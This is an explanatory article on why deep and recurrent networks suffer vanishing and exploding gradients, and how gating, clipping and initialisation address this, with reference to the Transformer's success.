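# Gradient stabilisation in deep learning and the success of Transformers

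## What goes wrong when a deep network is trained by gradient descent?

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs are close to the right answers. Nearly all training relies on the gradient, which measures how the error changes when each weight changes slightly. The gradient is computed backwards from the output, and in a network that has many layers or reads a long sequence, it tends to shrink to almost nothing or become enormous before it reaches the early layers.

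Researchers have adopted six main techniques to address this and related failures: gating, gradient clipping, careful initialisation, residual connections, normalisation and learning-rate schedules. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, uses most of them. Whether they deserve credit for its success depends on what goes wrong without them.

### Gradient descent and backpropagation

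A new network starts with random weights and gives nonsense answers. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the answers are. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. Language models usually have a loss that is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. Either way, gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

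$$\Delta w = -\varepsilon \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $E$ is the loss, $\partial E/\partial w$ is the gradient's entry for the weight $w$, and $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training is very slow if the learning rate is very small, but a large one makes the step overshoot, because the gradient only describes the loss close to the current weights.

Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in two passes, whereas nudging each weight and rerunning the network would take a million runs per step for a network with a million weights. The forward pass computes each layer's outputs from bottom to top and stores them. The backward pass starts at the top, where the effect of each output on the loss is easy to calculate, and uses the chain rule to calculate the effect of each lower layer in turn, down to the input.

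Rumelhart and colleagues used gradient descent to train a small network to detect mirror symmetry in a row of six binary inputs, which took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. They also trained a five-layer network on family relationships. They said the most obvious drawback was that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that is better than its neighbours but not the best, but they reported that this very rarely did much harm. They did not report problems with the size of the gradient, and there was little reason to expect any with so few layers.

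### The gradient as a long product

Suppose layer $l$ computes its outputs $h_l$ from the outputs of the layer below as $h_l = \phi(W_l h_{l-1})$, where $W_l$ is the weight matrix and $\phi$ is the activation function. Two traditional activation functions are the sigmoid and tanh, which squash any number into the ranges from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1, respectively.

The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how much each of its outputs changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. For this layer it is $J_l = D_l W_l$, where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of $\phi$ at the current inputs. The chain rule then gives the gradient that arrives at layer $k$ of a network with $L$ layers:

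$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial h_k} = J_{k+1}^{\top} J_{k+2}^{\top} \cdots J_L^{\top} \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial h_L}$$

There is one Jacobian for every layer above $k$. (The symbol $\top$ means that rows and columns swap places, since the signal now travels backwards.)

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a state $h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $U$ holds the weights on that input. Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out that a recurrent network that runs for three steps is equivalent to a layered network with one layer per step and the same weights in each layer. Rewriting the network this way is called unrolling in time. For the purposes of training, a recurrent network that reads a 100-word text is therefore about 100 layers deep. The gradient that reaches the first word is again a product of Jacobians, one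 $D_t W$ for each step, with the same matrix $W$ in all of them.

Repeating a single matrix makes the problem worse because the matrix tends to stretch or shrink the same directions every time. When every layer has its own matrix, stretching in one layer can partly offset shrinking in another.

The arithmetic is easiest to see if each Jacobian is just one number:

| Factor per layer or step | Layers or steps | What is left of a gradient of 1 |
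|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | about 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 100 | about 0.00003 |
| 1.1 | 100 | about 14,000 |

The exponential shrinking in the upper two rows is the vanishing gradient, and the growth in the last row is the exploding gradient. In their lecture slides *Exploding and Vanishing Gradients*, Grosse and Ba work the same example over 50 steps, where a factor of 0.9 gives about 0.005 and a factor of 1.1 gives about 117. Doubling the number of steps squares both results. They also point out that squashing functions keep the values bounded in the forward pass, but the backward pass is linear, so nothing in it stops the growth.

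The factor 0.25 in the table is the sigmoid's maximum slope. With weights of 1, ten sigmoid layers therefore leave at most a millionth of the gradient. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) gives a general condition for recurrent networks. If the slope of the activation function never exceeds $\gamma$ (1 for tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid), and the largest singular value of the recurrent matrix $W$ is below $1/\gamma$, then the contributions of distant steps must vanish exponentially. The paper states the condition with the largest eigenvalue, but its proof strictly needs the largest singular value, which is the most by which $W$ can stretch any vector. Above this limit, gradients can explode but don't have to, since the actual slopes may be far below their maximum.

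Neither starting with larger weights nor raising the learning rate solves the vanishing gradient problem. Hochreiter showed in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* (1998) that every factor along a path through sigmoid units stays below 1 as long as the weights are below 4.0, and much larger weights push the units onto the ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. A higher learning rate multiplies the influence of recent and distant inputs alike, so their ratio stays as lopsided as before.

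### What the two failures do to learning

When the gradient vanishes in an ordinary layered network, the early layers barely change. The later layers keep learning, but their input comes from early layers that are still nearly random.

Recurrent networks fail in a less obvious way. They use the same weights at every step, so the gradient for those weights is a sum of contributions from all the steps. Contributions from distant steps are tiny compared with those from recent ones. The total gradient may therefore look healthy and the loss may fall while the network learns to use only the last few inputs. An input 50 steps back has almost no effect on the weights, even if it is the one that matters.

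Hochreiter's 1998 paper shows that this problem can appear even over short gaps. The task had only two training sequences, identical except that each began and ended with its own symbol, so the network had to remember the first symbol to predict the last. Real-time recurrent learning, an older training method, succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the gap was four steps, but in none when it was ten.

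An exploding gradient can erase the progress of all earlier updates in a single step. In the simplest recurrent network, one weight multiplies a single number at every step, so $x_t = x_0 w^t$. The derivative of $x_t$ with respect to the weight is $t x_0 w^{t-1}$, which is about 1.25 million for $w = 1.1$, $x_0 = 1$ and 100 steps. With a learning rate of 0.001 and an error signal of 1, one update changes the weight, which was 1.1, by about 1,250.

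Pascanu and colleagues plotted the loss for a slightly richer case, a single sigmoid unit that has to reach a target value after 50 steps. The loss surface has a smooth valley with a steep wall beside it. Gradient descent makes reasonable progress along the valley until it reaches the wall, where one huge step throws the weights far away. They hypothesised that such walls are typical, because the curvature tends to explode where the gradient does, but they derived this only for the linear case.

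### Hochreiter's thesis and the conflict over memory

The analysis goes back to Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, in which he investigated why recurrent networks take so long to learn to remember an early input. He traced an error backwards and found that a product of weights and slopes scales it, and that this product shrinks or grows exponentially. A weight whose gradient is too small hardly changes, while one whose gradient is too large changes so much with every update that it never settles on a good value.

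Hochreiter also estimated how quickly the error shrinks. In his experiments, the sigmoid units mostly had activations between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an average slope of about 0.22, and the weights started with an average size of 0.1. Along any single path, the error therefore shrinks to about 2% of its size with each step, and to about a hundred-thousandth after three steps. A real network adds up the error from many paths, but these contributions have different signs and partly cancel. So the usual practice of starting with small weights, though sensible in itself, guaranteed that training would start slowly.

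His remedy was to design a unit through which the error flows back unchanged. If a unit feeds into itself with weight $w$, the slope of its activation function times $w$ must always equal 1, and with a fixed weight this is only possible if the unit is linear. The simplest version has $w = 1$ and adds each new input to its old value, so its value can grow without limit unless the sequence has boundaries at which to reset it.

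A switch would be a better memory, so Hochreiter looked at a sigmoid unit with two stable resting values, $z$ and $1-z$, to which it returns after a small disturbance. These values are stable only if $w z (1-z)$ is below 1, but the error flows back at full strength only if this expression equals 1. It approaches 1 only as $z$ approaches $1/2$, where the two resting values merge and the unit has no distinct states left to store anything in. He concluded that stable storage and constant error flow conflict.

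Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, proved a much more general version of this conflict. They wanted a network to store information for any length of time, resist irrelevant fluctuations in its input, and learn to do both in reasonable time. In a minimal test, a single tanh unit had to hold one bit, ending with an output near 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. Training could adjust the first three inputs and the unit's weight on itself, and all later inputs were random noise. A solution exists whenever the self-weight is above 1, because the unit then has two stable states. Yet with sequences of 20 steps, training rarely found a solution when the noise was strong or the initial self-weight was small. When they fixed the noise and the initial self-weight and lengthened the sequence, success became extremely rare.

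Their theorem explains why. A network stores a bit robustly if its state sits near an attractor, a state (or set of states) that it moves back towards after a disturbance. This removes noise because two slightly different states become more alike with every step. But the derivative of the present state with respect to an earlier one measures how much of a small early difference remains, so it must go to zero too. If the network instead operates where small differences grow, the gradient doesn't vanish, but noise can push the state to the wrong attractor.

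Training is difficult, for example, when one part of a network has to detect an event and another has to remember it. Until the memory works, the detector's output barely affects the final error, so the detector gets almost no gradient. Once the memory works, it shrinks the gradient that the detector needs.

The result assumes that the network stores information in hyperbolic attractors, which strictly pull nearby states together. Bengio and colleagues concluded that gradient descent becomes less and less efficient as the time span grows, not that training is impossible. In some of their tasks, starting with short sequences quickly brought the weights into the right region. Simulated annealing, a random search that needs no gradient, also did well, though training took about ten times as long or longer. But their networks had at most about 25 weights, and random search is impractical with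 millions.

The assumption about attractors does not hold for Hochreiter's linear unit. The unit does not pull states together, so it preserves the gradient, but it also preserves noise. Blocking irrelevant inputs before they reach the unit might give it both a usable gradient and a reliable memory. This is roughly the idea behind the LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates.

### The Transformer, and what counts as an explanation

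The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and passes all of them through a stack of blocks that have the same structure but separate weights. It carries no state from word to word, and during training each block processes all positions in parallel. A block has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it scores every position it may draw on, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and uses these proportions to average vectors derived from those positions. The feed-forward layer is a small ordinary network that processes each position separately. Each part also has a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output, and a normalisation step, which rescales the numbers to a standard size.

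Attention can connect two words 100 positions apart within one block, while a recurrent network needs 100 steps. This removes the long product over time but not the product over layers, since the gradient still has to cross 100 parts in a stack of 50 blocks. That is one reason Transformers have had residual connections and normalisation from the start.

A method can be necessary for training and still not explain why one architecture outperforms another that also uses it. Suppose a Transformer stops learning when its residual connections are removed. This shows that the Transformer needs them, but not that they are why it outperforms another architecture, which may also have residual connections and fail just as badly without them.

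A method can explain such a difference only if one architecture lacks it or benefits from it more than the other does. To test this, researchers have to train both architectures with and without the method and compare the gaps between them, since removing it from a Transformer alone is not enough. If recurrent networks lost to Transformers partly because they lacked methods that Transformers had, adding those methods should close part of the gap.

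## How did gating and clipping make recurrent networks trainable?

Gating changes the recurrent network's structure so that gradients can pass back through many time steps without vanishing, while clipping scales down any gradient that is too large. Both were in common use by 2014, when LSTMs were among the best systems for speech recognition, language modelling and translation.

### The constant-error path and its gates

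Hochreiter's linear unit feeds into itself with weight 1 and so sends the gradient back unchanged. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, named this loop the constant error carousel and explained why it isn't enough. If the unit should store one early input and ignore everything after it, training pushes the single weight on its input up to store the signal and down to stop later inputs from disturbing it. The outgoing weight has a similar problem, because it has to pass on the stored value at one moment and keep it away from other units the rest of the time.

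The solution was to add gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. An input gate scales what enters the memory cell, and an output gate scales what leaves it. Each gate has its own weights, which gradient descent trains along with the network's other weights.

The LSTM solved the two-sequence task in every trial with a gap of 100 steps, after about 5,000 training sequences on average, whereas real-time recurrent learning never solved it with a gap of ten. The LSTM also solved a harder version with random distractor symbols and gaps of at least 1,000 steps. All of these tasks were artificial, but Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had checked that they were not trivial, after finding that randomly guessing the weights solved many older benchmarks, including some from Bengio and colleagues, faster than the methods proposed for them.

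The 1997 LSTM cell could add to its memory but not erase it. If the inputs were mostly positive, the stored value drifted upwards until the squashing function at the cell's output was nearly flat, and the gradient vanished. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) found in *Learning to Forget* that the standard LSTM failed on benchmarks it had previously solved when the input ran continuously without a reset. They added a forget gate, which scales the old memory before new content is added, and the network solved these continual versions easily.

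With this change, one step of an LSTM looks as follows (some versions also let the gates see the cell's memory directly, through so-called peephole connections):

$$\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t \\
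h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ the output, $c_t$ the memory and $z_t$ the candidate for storage. The input, forget and output gates are $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$. The matrices $W$ act on the input, and the matrices $R$ act on the previous output. Each $b$ is a constant called a bias, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

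Suppose a cell holds 0.8 and an irrelevant input arrives with $z_t = -1$. With the forget gate at 0.99 and the input gate at 0.01, the new value is $0.99 \times 0.8 - 0.01 = 0.782$, so the memory hardly changes. If the gates swap values, the new input replaces the memory almost entirely.

### Why forget gates start close to 1

Along the direct path from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$, the gradient is multiplied by the forget gate's value $f_t$ at each step. A gate that stays at 0.99 keeps $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the gradient after 100 steps, while one that stays at 0.5 keeps less than a thousandth after ten.

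At the start of training, when the weights are small and random and the bias is zero, an LSTM's forget gate is close to $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, which causes a severe vanishing gradient. *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) recommended a forget bias of 1 for every LSTM. Gers and colleagues had given similar advice in 2000, but many practitioners had never heard of it.

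How high the bias should be depends on how long the network has to remember. According to Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Warp Time?*, a cell that should remember for about $T$ steps needs a forget gate near $1 - 1/T$, which means a bias of $\log(T-1)$. Applying this rule to a gate that stays at its initial value gives:

| Forget bias | Forget gate | Memory length $T$ | Gradient left after 100 steps |
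|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 steps | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.7 steps | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 0.88 | 8.4 steps | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | about 100 steps | 0.37 |

A bias of 1 therefore lengthens a cell's memory only modestly, and training has to extend it further. Tallec and Ollivier drew a different $T$ for each cell, up to the longest gap they expected, and set the input gate's bias to the negative of the forget gate's. This clearly beat the standard initialisation on artificial memory tasks with gaps of hundreds of steps, but made little or no improvement on tasks that depended mainly on recent inputs.

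They also had a different explanation of what gates are for. If someone inserts a fixed number of blanks between the inputs, an ordinary recurrent network may become unable to learn a task that was easy before. The network needs a way to slow down, for example by keeping a share $1-\alpha$ of its old state at every step:

$$h_{t+1} = \alpha \tanh(W x_t + R h_t + b) + (1-\alpha)\, h_t$$

A constant $\alpha$ is enough if the blanks are regular, but if the pace varies, $\alpha$ has to vary with the input. A learned $\alpha$ that depends on the input is a gate. On this account, gates also let a network of a given size represent a wider range of behaviour. Jozefowicz and colleagues instead wrote that the LSTM has no representational advantage and is simply easier to train.

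### Which parts of the LSTM matter

Two large studies in 2015 removed the LSTM's parts one at a time. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard version with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music. They tried 200 random combinations of learning rate, network size and other settings for each version on each dataset, 5,400 runs in all, and compared the best tenth of each 200. Searching separately for each version guards against a common flaw in ablations, where a variant does worse only because the researchers tuned the settings for the original.

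Removing either the forget gate or the tanh applied to the memory before output significantly hurt performance on all three datasets. Removing the input gate or the output gate hurt performance on speech and handwriting but not on music. Neither peephole connections nor tying the forget gate to the input gate, so that $f_t = 1 - i_t$, made a significant difference.

Tied gates are also a feature of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014 as a simpler alternative to the LSTM. It has no separate memory cell and no output gate:

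$$\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + R_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\
u_t &= \sigma(W_u x_t + R_u h_{t-1} + b_u) \\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + R_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h) \\
h_t &= u_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-u_t) \odot \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}$$

In the GRU, the update gate $u_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, and the reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of it goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$. Because the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, which lies between −1 and 1, it can't grow without bound. Greff and colleagues suggested that this is why the GRU works without a squashing function at its output.

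Jozefowicz and colleagues tested both designs on three tasks: adding and subtracting numbers hidden among distractor symbols, predicting the next character of artificial XML code, and predicting the next word of the Penn Treebank, about a million words of English. For the last task, the table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Network | Arithmetic, accuracy | XML, accuracy | Penn Treebank, perplexity |
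|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tanh network | 29.5% | 32.1% | 97.7 |
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM, forget bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
| LSTM without input gate | 75.1% | 41.4% | 85.1 |
| LSTM without output gate | 86.7% | 42.1% | 82.3 |
| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3% | 23.4% | 100.8 |
| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |

Without its forget gate, the LSTM did no better than the plain network on any of the three tasks. Jozefowicz and colleagues nevertheless described the gate as relatively unimportant in language modelling. Their claim fits the smaller models from their architecture search, where removing the gate barely changed accuracy, but not the perplexities in the table, which come from larger models trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training).

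In these results, removing the forget gate does more damage than removing any other gate, even though it fixes $f_t$ at 1, the best possible value for the gradient on the direct path. Gating therefore seems to do more than preserve the gradient, and the network evidently needs to erase stored information. Gradients may still be part of the reason, since a memory that is never erased can drift to values where the output tanh is flat and passes little gradient. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, kept only the forget gate and set the biases by Tallec and Ollivier's method. Their reduced network beat the standard LSTM on several benchmarks.

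Jozefowicz and colleagues also searched automatically through about 10,000 other architectures. Some did better on particular tasks, but none consistently beat both the LSTM and the GRU.

### Why gates do not prevent explosion

Since a forget gate never exceeds 1, the direct path can't make the gradient explode. But the old memory also affects the new one indirectly, by way of the output $h_{t-1}$, which feeds into the gates and the candidate. For a single cell with recurrent weights $r_f$, $r_i$ and $r_z$, and leaving aside a further route through the output gate, the full factor for one step is:

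$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = f_t + o_{t-1}\left(1-\tanh^2 c_{t-1}\right)\left[r_f f_t(1-f_t)\,c_{t-1} + r_i i_t(1-i_t)\,z_t + r_z i_t(1-z_t^2)\right]$$

The recurrent weights in the brackets have no upper limit. If the forget gate is 0.9 and the second term adds 0.2, the factor is 1.1, and multiplying by it over many steps makes the gradient explode.

The 1997 LSTM avoided exploding gradients because Hochreiter and Schmidhuber deliberately left the indirect path, through the gates and the cell's input, out of the gradient. Errors could travel back through the memory for any number of steps, but those that left it updated the weights at the gate or input and went no further. Graves and Schmidhuber later used the full gradient, which is easier to check numerically but can explode.

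*FlashRNN* (2024) describes a library for running traditional recurrent networks quickly on graphics processors. Users can limit the indirect term after every time step or set it to zero. Setting it to zero speeds up training but typically worsens convergence, so the indirect path evidently carries useful information. The paper also notes that the risk of explosion is rarely a limitation in practice.

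### Gradient clipping

Clipping by norm treats the whole gradient $g$ as an arrow, with length $\lVert g \rVert$, and shortens it if it is longer than a threshold $c$:

$$\tilde g = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } \lVert g\rVert \le c \\ c\, g/\lVert g\rVert & \text{if } \lVert g\rVert > c \end{cases}$$

The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it to a threshold of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way. In the earlier example of a single weight with a gradient of 1.25 million, a threshold of 1 cuts the update from 1,250 to 0.001.

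Mikolov had instead limited each entry of the gradient separately when training his recurrent language models, a method he described in his 2012 doctoral thesis. This turns (3, 4) into (1, 1) at the same threshold and so changes the gradient's direction. Pascanu and colleagues preferred to rescale the whole gradient because the step then still goes downhill on the current batch of examples, but they found the two methods work about equally well in practice.

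They justified clipping by picturing the loss surface as a valley beside a steep wall. At the wall, the gradient descent step points back towards the valley but is too long. Clipping shortens the step so that it lands in the smooth region next to the wall, where ordinary gradient descent can carry on. This relies on the valley being wide compared with the clipped step. To choose the threshold, they suggested looking at the average gradient length over many updates, and they found training was not very sensitive to the exact value.

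"On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks" reports that clipping reduced the test loss on next-character prediction from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character and the training loss from 1.46 to 1.34. Because the training loss also fell, the paper concludes that clipping solves an optimisation problem and does not merely prevent overfitting. Clipping did not fix vanishing gradients. When a network had to report the order of two symbols in a sequence, clipping helped if the sequence was short, but beyond 20 steps training failed with or without it. Adding a penalty for gradients that grow or shrink as they propagate backwards let every run succeed on sequences of up to 200 steps.

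Exploding gradients could be fixed with three lines of clipping code, while vanishing gradients required a new, gated architecture, partly because explosion is easier to detect. An exploding gradient can be identified by measuring its length. A near-zero gradient for a distant input is ambiguous, as the lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) point out, because the network may have failed to learn a dependency or there may be none to learn. Rescaling a vanishing gradient wouldn't help anyway, because, like a higher learning rate, it would enlarge the contributions of near and distant inputs by the same factor.

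Clipping soon became part of training LSTMs. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), Graves clipped each derivative entering the LSTM layers individually. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le capped the gradient's norm at 5 in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), which used deep LSTMs to translate from English to French. But clipping was not always necessary or helpful. Greff and colleagues found that limiting gradients to between −1 and 1 made speech recognition worse, perhaps because the range was too tight. They trained on handwriting and music without clipping.

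Recurrent networks therefore had clipping several years before the Transformer appeared, so a lack of it can't be why they fell behind.

### Two later theories of why clipping helps

The picture of the wall concerns rare accidents, but clipping may also speed up ordinary training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training*, measured the gradient and the curvature of the loss while an LSTM language model was training. Curvature is how quickly the gradient itself changes, and the higher it is, the smaller the safe learning rate. Standard theory assumes that it stays below a fixed limit. They found that it varied greatly and tended to be high where the gradient was long, so they proposed a weaker assumption:

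$$\lVert \nabla^2 f(x)\rVert \le L_0 + L_1 \lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert$$

The left side is the curvature, and $L_0$ and $L_1$ are constants. A safe learning rate is then roughly $1/(L_0 + L_1\lVert\nabla f\rVert)$, which is almost exactly the rate that clipping produces. It is nearly constant when the gradient is short and shrinks in inverse proportion to the gradient's length when the gradient is long, so the step never gets much longer than $1/L_1$.

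Clipping allows a larger learning rate, as the function $f(x) = x^4$ shows. At $x = 10$ the gradient is 4,000, and a learning rate of 0.005 moves $x$ to −10, so without clipping a fixed rate must be smaller than 0.005. A rate that small is needlessly slow near the minimum. With the gradient clipped at 1, a learning rate of 0.1 is safe throughout. Descending the steep part takes about a hundred short steps, and after that every step is at least 20 times as long as the unclipped rate would allow from the same point.

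Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, $\epsilon$ the gradient length at which training stops, and $M$ the largest gradient anywhere the loss is no higher than at the start. Up to constant factors, and for $L_0$ and $L_1$ of at least 1, the number of steps is

$$\text{clipped: at most } \frac{L_0\Delta}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{L_1^2\Delta}{L_0}, \qquad \text{fixed rate: at least about } \frac{L_1 M \Delta}{\epsilon^2 \log M}.$$

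Only the second expression contains $M$, so clipping can be faster by any factor if the starting point is bad enough. However, this comparison is with a fixed learning rate, and real training runs usually change the learning rate over time. The proof also uses exact gradients, while real training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. For estimated gradients, the paper gives an upper limit on the number of steps for each method but no matching lower limit for ordinary gradient descent, so the result doesn't establish how much slower gradient descent is. It also assumes that the error in the estimate never exceeds a fixed size.

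A rival theory rejects the assumption that gradient noise has finite variance. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues argued in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2020) that the noise in language-model gradients is heavy-tailed, with occasional gradients so extreme that the variance may be infinite. Gradient descent can then fail to converge, because a single bad batch can undo a great deal of progress. Clipping limits the damage from any one batch, but it introduces a bias because it also shortens large gradients that are correct. Instead of finite variance, the theory needs the weaker condition that the size of the noise, raised to some power between one and two, has a finite average.

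Both theories predict that clipping helps language models more than image classifiers. The 2019 paper found an especially strong link between curvature and gradient length in language modelling, and the 2020 paper found heavy tails when training BERT, a Transformer for language, but not when training an image network. Clipping does help more with language, but this doesn't favour either theory. A better test is to compute the gradient from the whole dataset at every step, which removes the noise but not the curvature. If clipping still speeds up training, noise can't be the whole explanation.

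### Clipping in current language models

The lecture notes *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) call clipping almost standard in the training of large language models. A common choice is to clip the norm of the entire gradient at 1.0, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020 and DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Su (2026), in *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, used the same threshold for Transformers with about 450 million and 1 billion parameters.

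Clipping now serves a somewhat different purpose. In plain gradient descent, a gradient 1,000 times too long causes a step 1,000 times too long. Su trained the weight matrices with Muon, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and then rescales the result to a standard size, so the step's length hardly depends on the gradient's. Clipping still stops one extreme batch from dominating the average. Adam, a more widely used optimiser, also divides out much of the gradient's scale.

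A fixed threshold can be too loose late in training, when typical gradients may be much shorter than at the start. Adaptive clipping adjusts the threshold automatically. Some versions compare each gradient with the lengths of recent ones, much as Pascanu and colleagues suggested doing by hand. In *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021), Brock and colleagues compared the length of the gradient for each unit's weights with the length of the weights. If the allowed ratio is 0.01 and the weights have length 10, the method clips their gradient at length 0.1. This limits the relative change in each unit's weights. Because each unit's gradient is clipped separately, a large gradient in one part of the network doesn't shrink the updates elsewhere.

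### What gates do in Transformers

Many current Transformers have gates in their feed-forward layers. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies by a second matrix. The popular gated version, SwiGLU, computes two lists from the input and multiplies them together:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2\left[\text{swish}(W_1 x) \odot W_3 x\right], \qquad \text{swish}(a) = a\,\sigma(a)$$

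Unlike an LSTM gate, the swish gate in SwiGLU has no upper limit. Doubling a large input can roughly quadruple the product of the gate and the signal it multiplies, so SwiGLU can amplify a signal as well as block it. Some large models clamp its values for this reason.

Gated attention is closer to the original idea. Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied a version that multiplies attention's output by a sigmoid gate, which the model computes from the same input. In Su's experiments with the smaller model size, the gate helped modestly, lowering perplexity from 14.79 to 14.64 and raising average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 48.1% to 48.8%. Mixing information from the first layer into the attention of all later layers lowered perplexity more, to 14.32, without any gate.

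Whether these gates still control the gradient depends largely on where they sit. An LSTM's forget gate lies on the main path through time, so the gradient is multiplied by a gate value at every step, or 100 times over 100 steps. The main path through a Transformer's layers consists of residual connections, which have no gates (Highway networks, a forerunner, did put gates there). A gate in attention or a feed-forward layer only scales what that part adds to the main path, so the gradient can still go around it even if it closes completely. Residual connections have thus taken over the forget gate's original role of keeping a path open over long distances, while modern recurrent models still use gates like the LSTM's.

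Gates can still affect training stability in Transformers. Qiu and colleagues reported that gated attention made training more stable and allowed higher learning rates. But gating doesn't guarantee stability. When Su combined gated attention with unnormalised first-layer information, a score for sudden jumps in the gradient rose from 0.0085 to 0.0108. Su's best explanation is that the two signals differed in scale, so the gate used part of its capacity to correct the mismatch instead of filtering. The score fell to 0.0054 in a version that normalised the added signal and took it from a separate module outside the stack of layers.

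## How did initialisation and residual connections remove the limit on depth?

Gates protected the gradient across time steps, but gradients in ordinary layered networks can also become unstable across layers. From 2006 to about 2010, researchers widely believed that a deep network needed pre-training, in which the layers learn one at a time before ordinary training begins. The first layer learns to pick out patterns in unlabelled data, the second learns patterns in the first layer's outputs, and so on. Gradient descent then trains the whole network on the actual task. Glorot and Bengio observed in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010) that nobody seemed to have trained deep networks successfully before 2006, and that every success since then had relied on a new way of initialising or training them.

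It was unclear why pre-training helped. Earlier work had found that training the layers one at a time helped even with labelled data alone, so the unlabelled data could not be the whole reason. Glorot and Bengio instead investigated what goes wrong when gradient descent starts from random weights.

### Keeping signals the same size

Glorot and Bengio trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. With sigmoid units and four hidden layers, the outputs of the last hidden layer quickly fell to almost 0, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, and took a long time to recover. With five hidden layers, they never recovered. Glorot and Bengio hypothesised that the outputs of the untrained lower layers are useless for the task, so training first suppresses their effect by pushing the last hidden layer's outputs towards 0. Outputs near 0 do less harm with tanh units, because tanh is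 steepest at 0.

They then worked out how large the initial weights should be. Suppose a unit adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, so $y = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. If the weights and inputs are independent and average zero, each product has variance $\text{Var}(w)\,\text{Var}(x)$, and the variances of independent terms add up:

$$\text{Var}(y) = n \,\text{Var}(w)\,\text{Var}(x)$$

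Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by $n\,\text{Var}(w)$. If this factor is one half, 50 layers leave $0.5^{50}$ of the variance, or about $10^{-15}$. The typical size of the signal, the square root of the variance, falls to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of what it was. The factor has to be 1 for the signal to keep its size, so the weights need a variance of $1/n$. The common practice at the time was to draw them uniformly between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, which gives a variance of only $1/(3n)$.

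The backward pass follows the same rule, except that $n$ now counts the units that receive a unit's output. If a layer has $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the forward pass requires a weight variance of $1/n_{\text{in}}$ and the backward pass requires $1/n_{\text{out}}$. Glorot and Bengio compromised on $2/(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$, which satisfies both conditions when all layers have the same width.

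With the old initialisation, the error signal shrank on its way down the network, as expected, but the weight gradients at the start of training were surprisingly about the same size in every layer. A weight's gradient is the product of the signal coming up and the error signal coming down. The signal coming up is weakest at the top and the error signal is weakest at the bottom, so the two effects cancel. However, the weight gradients in all layers shrink as the network gets deeper.

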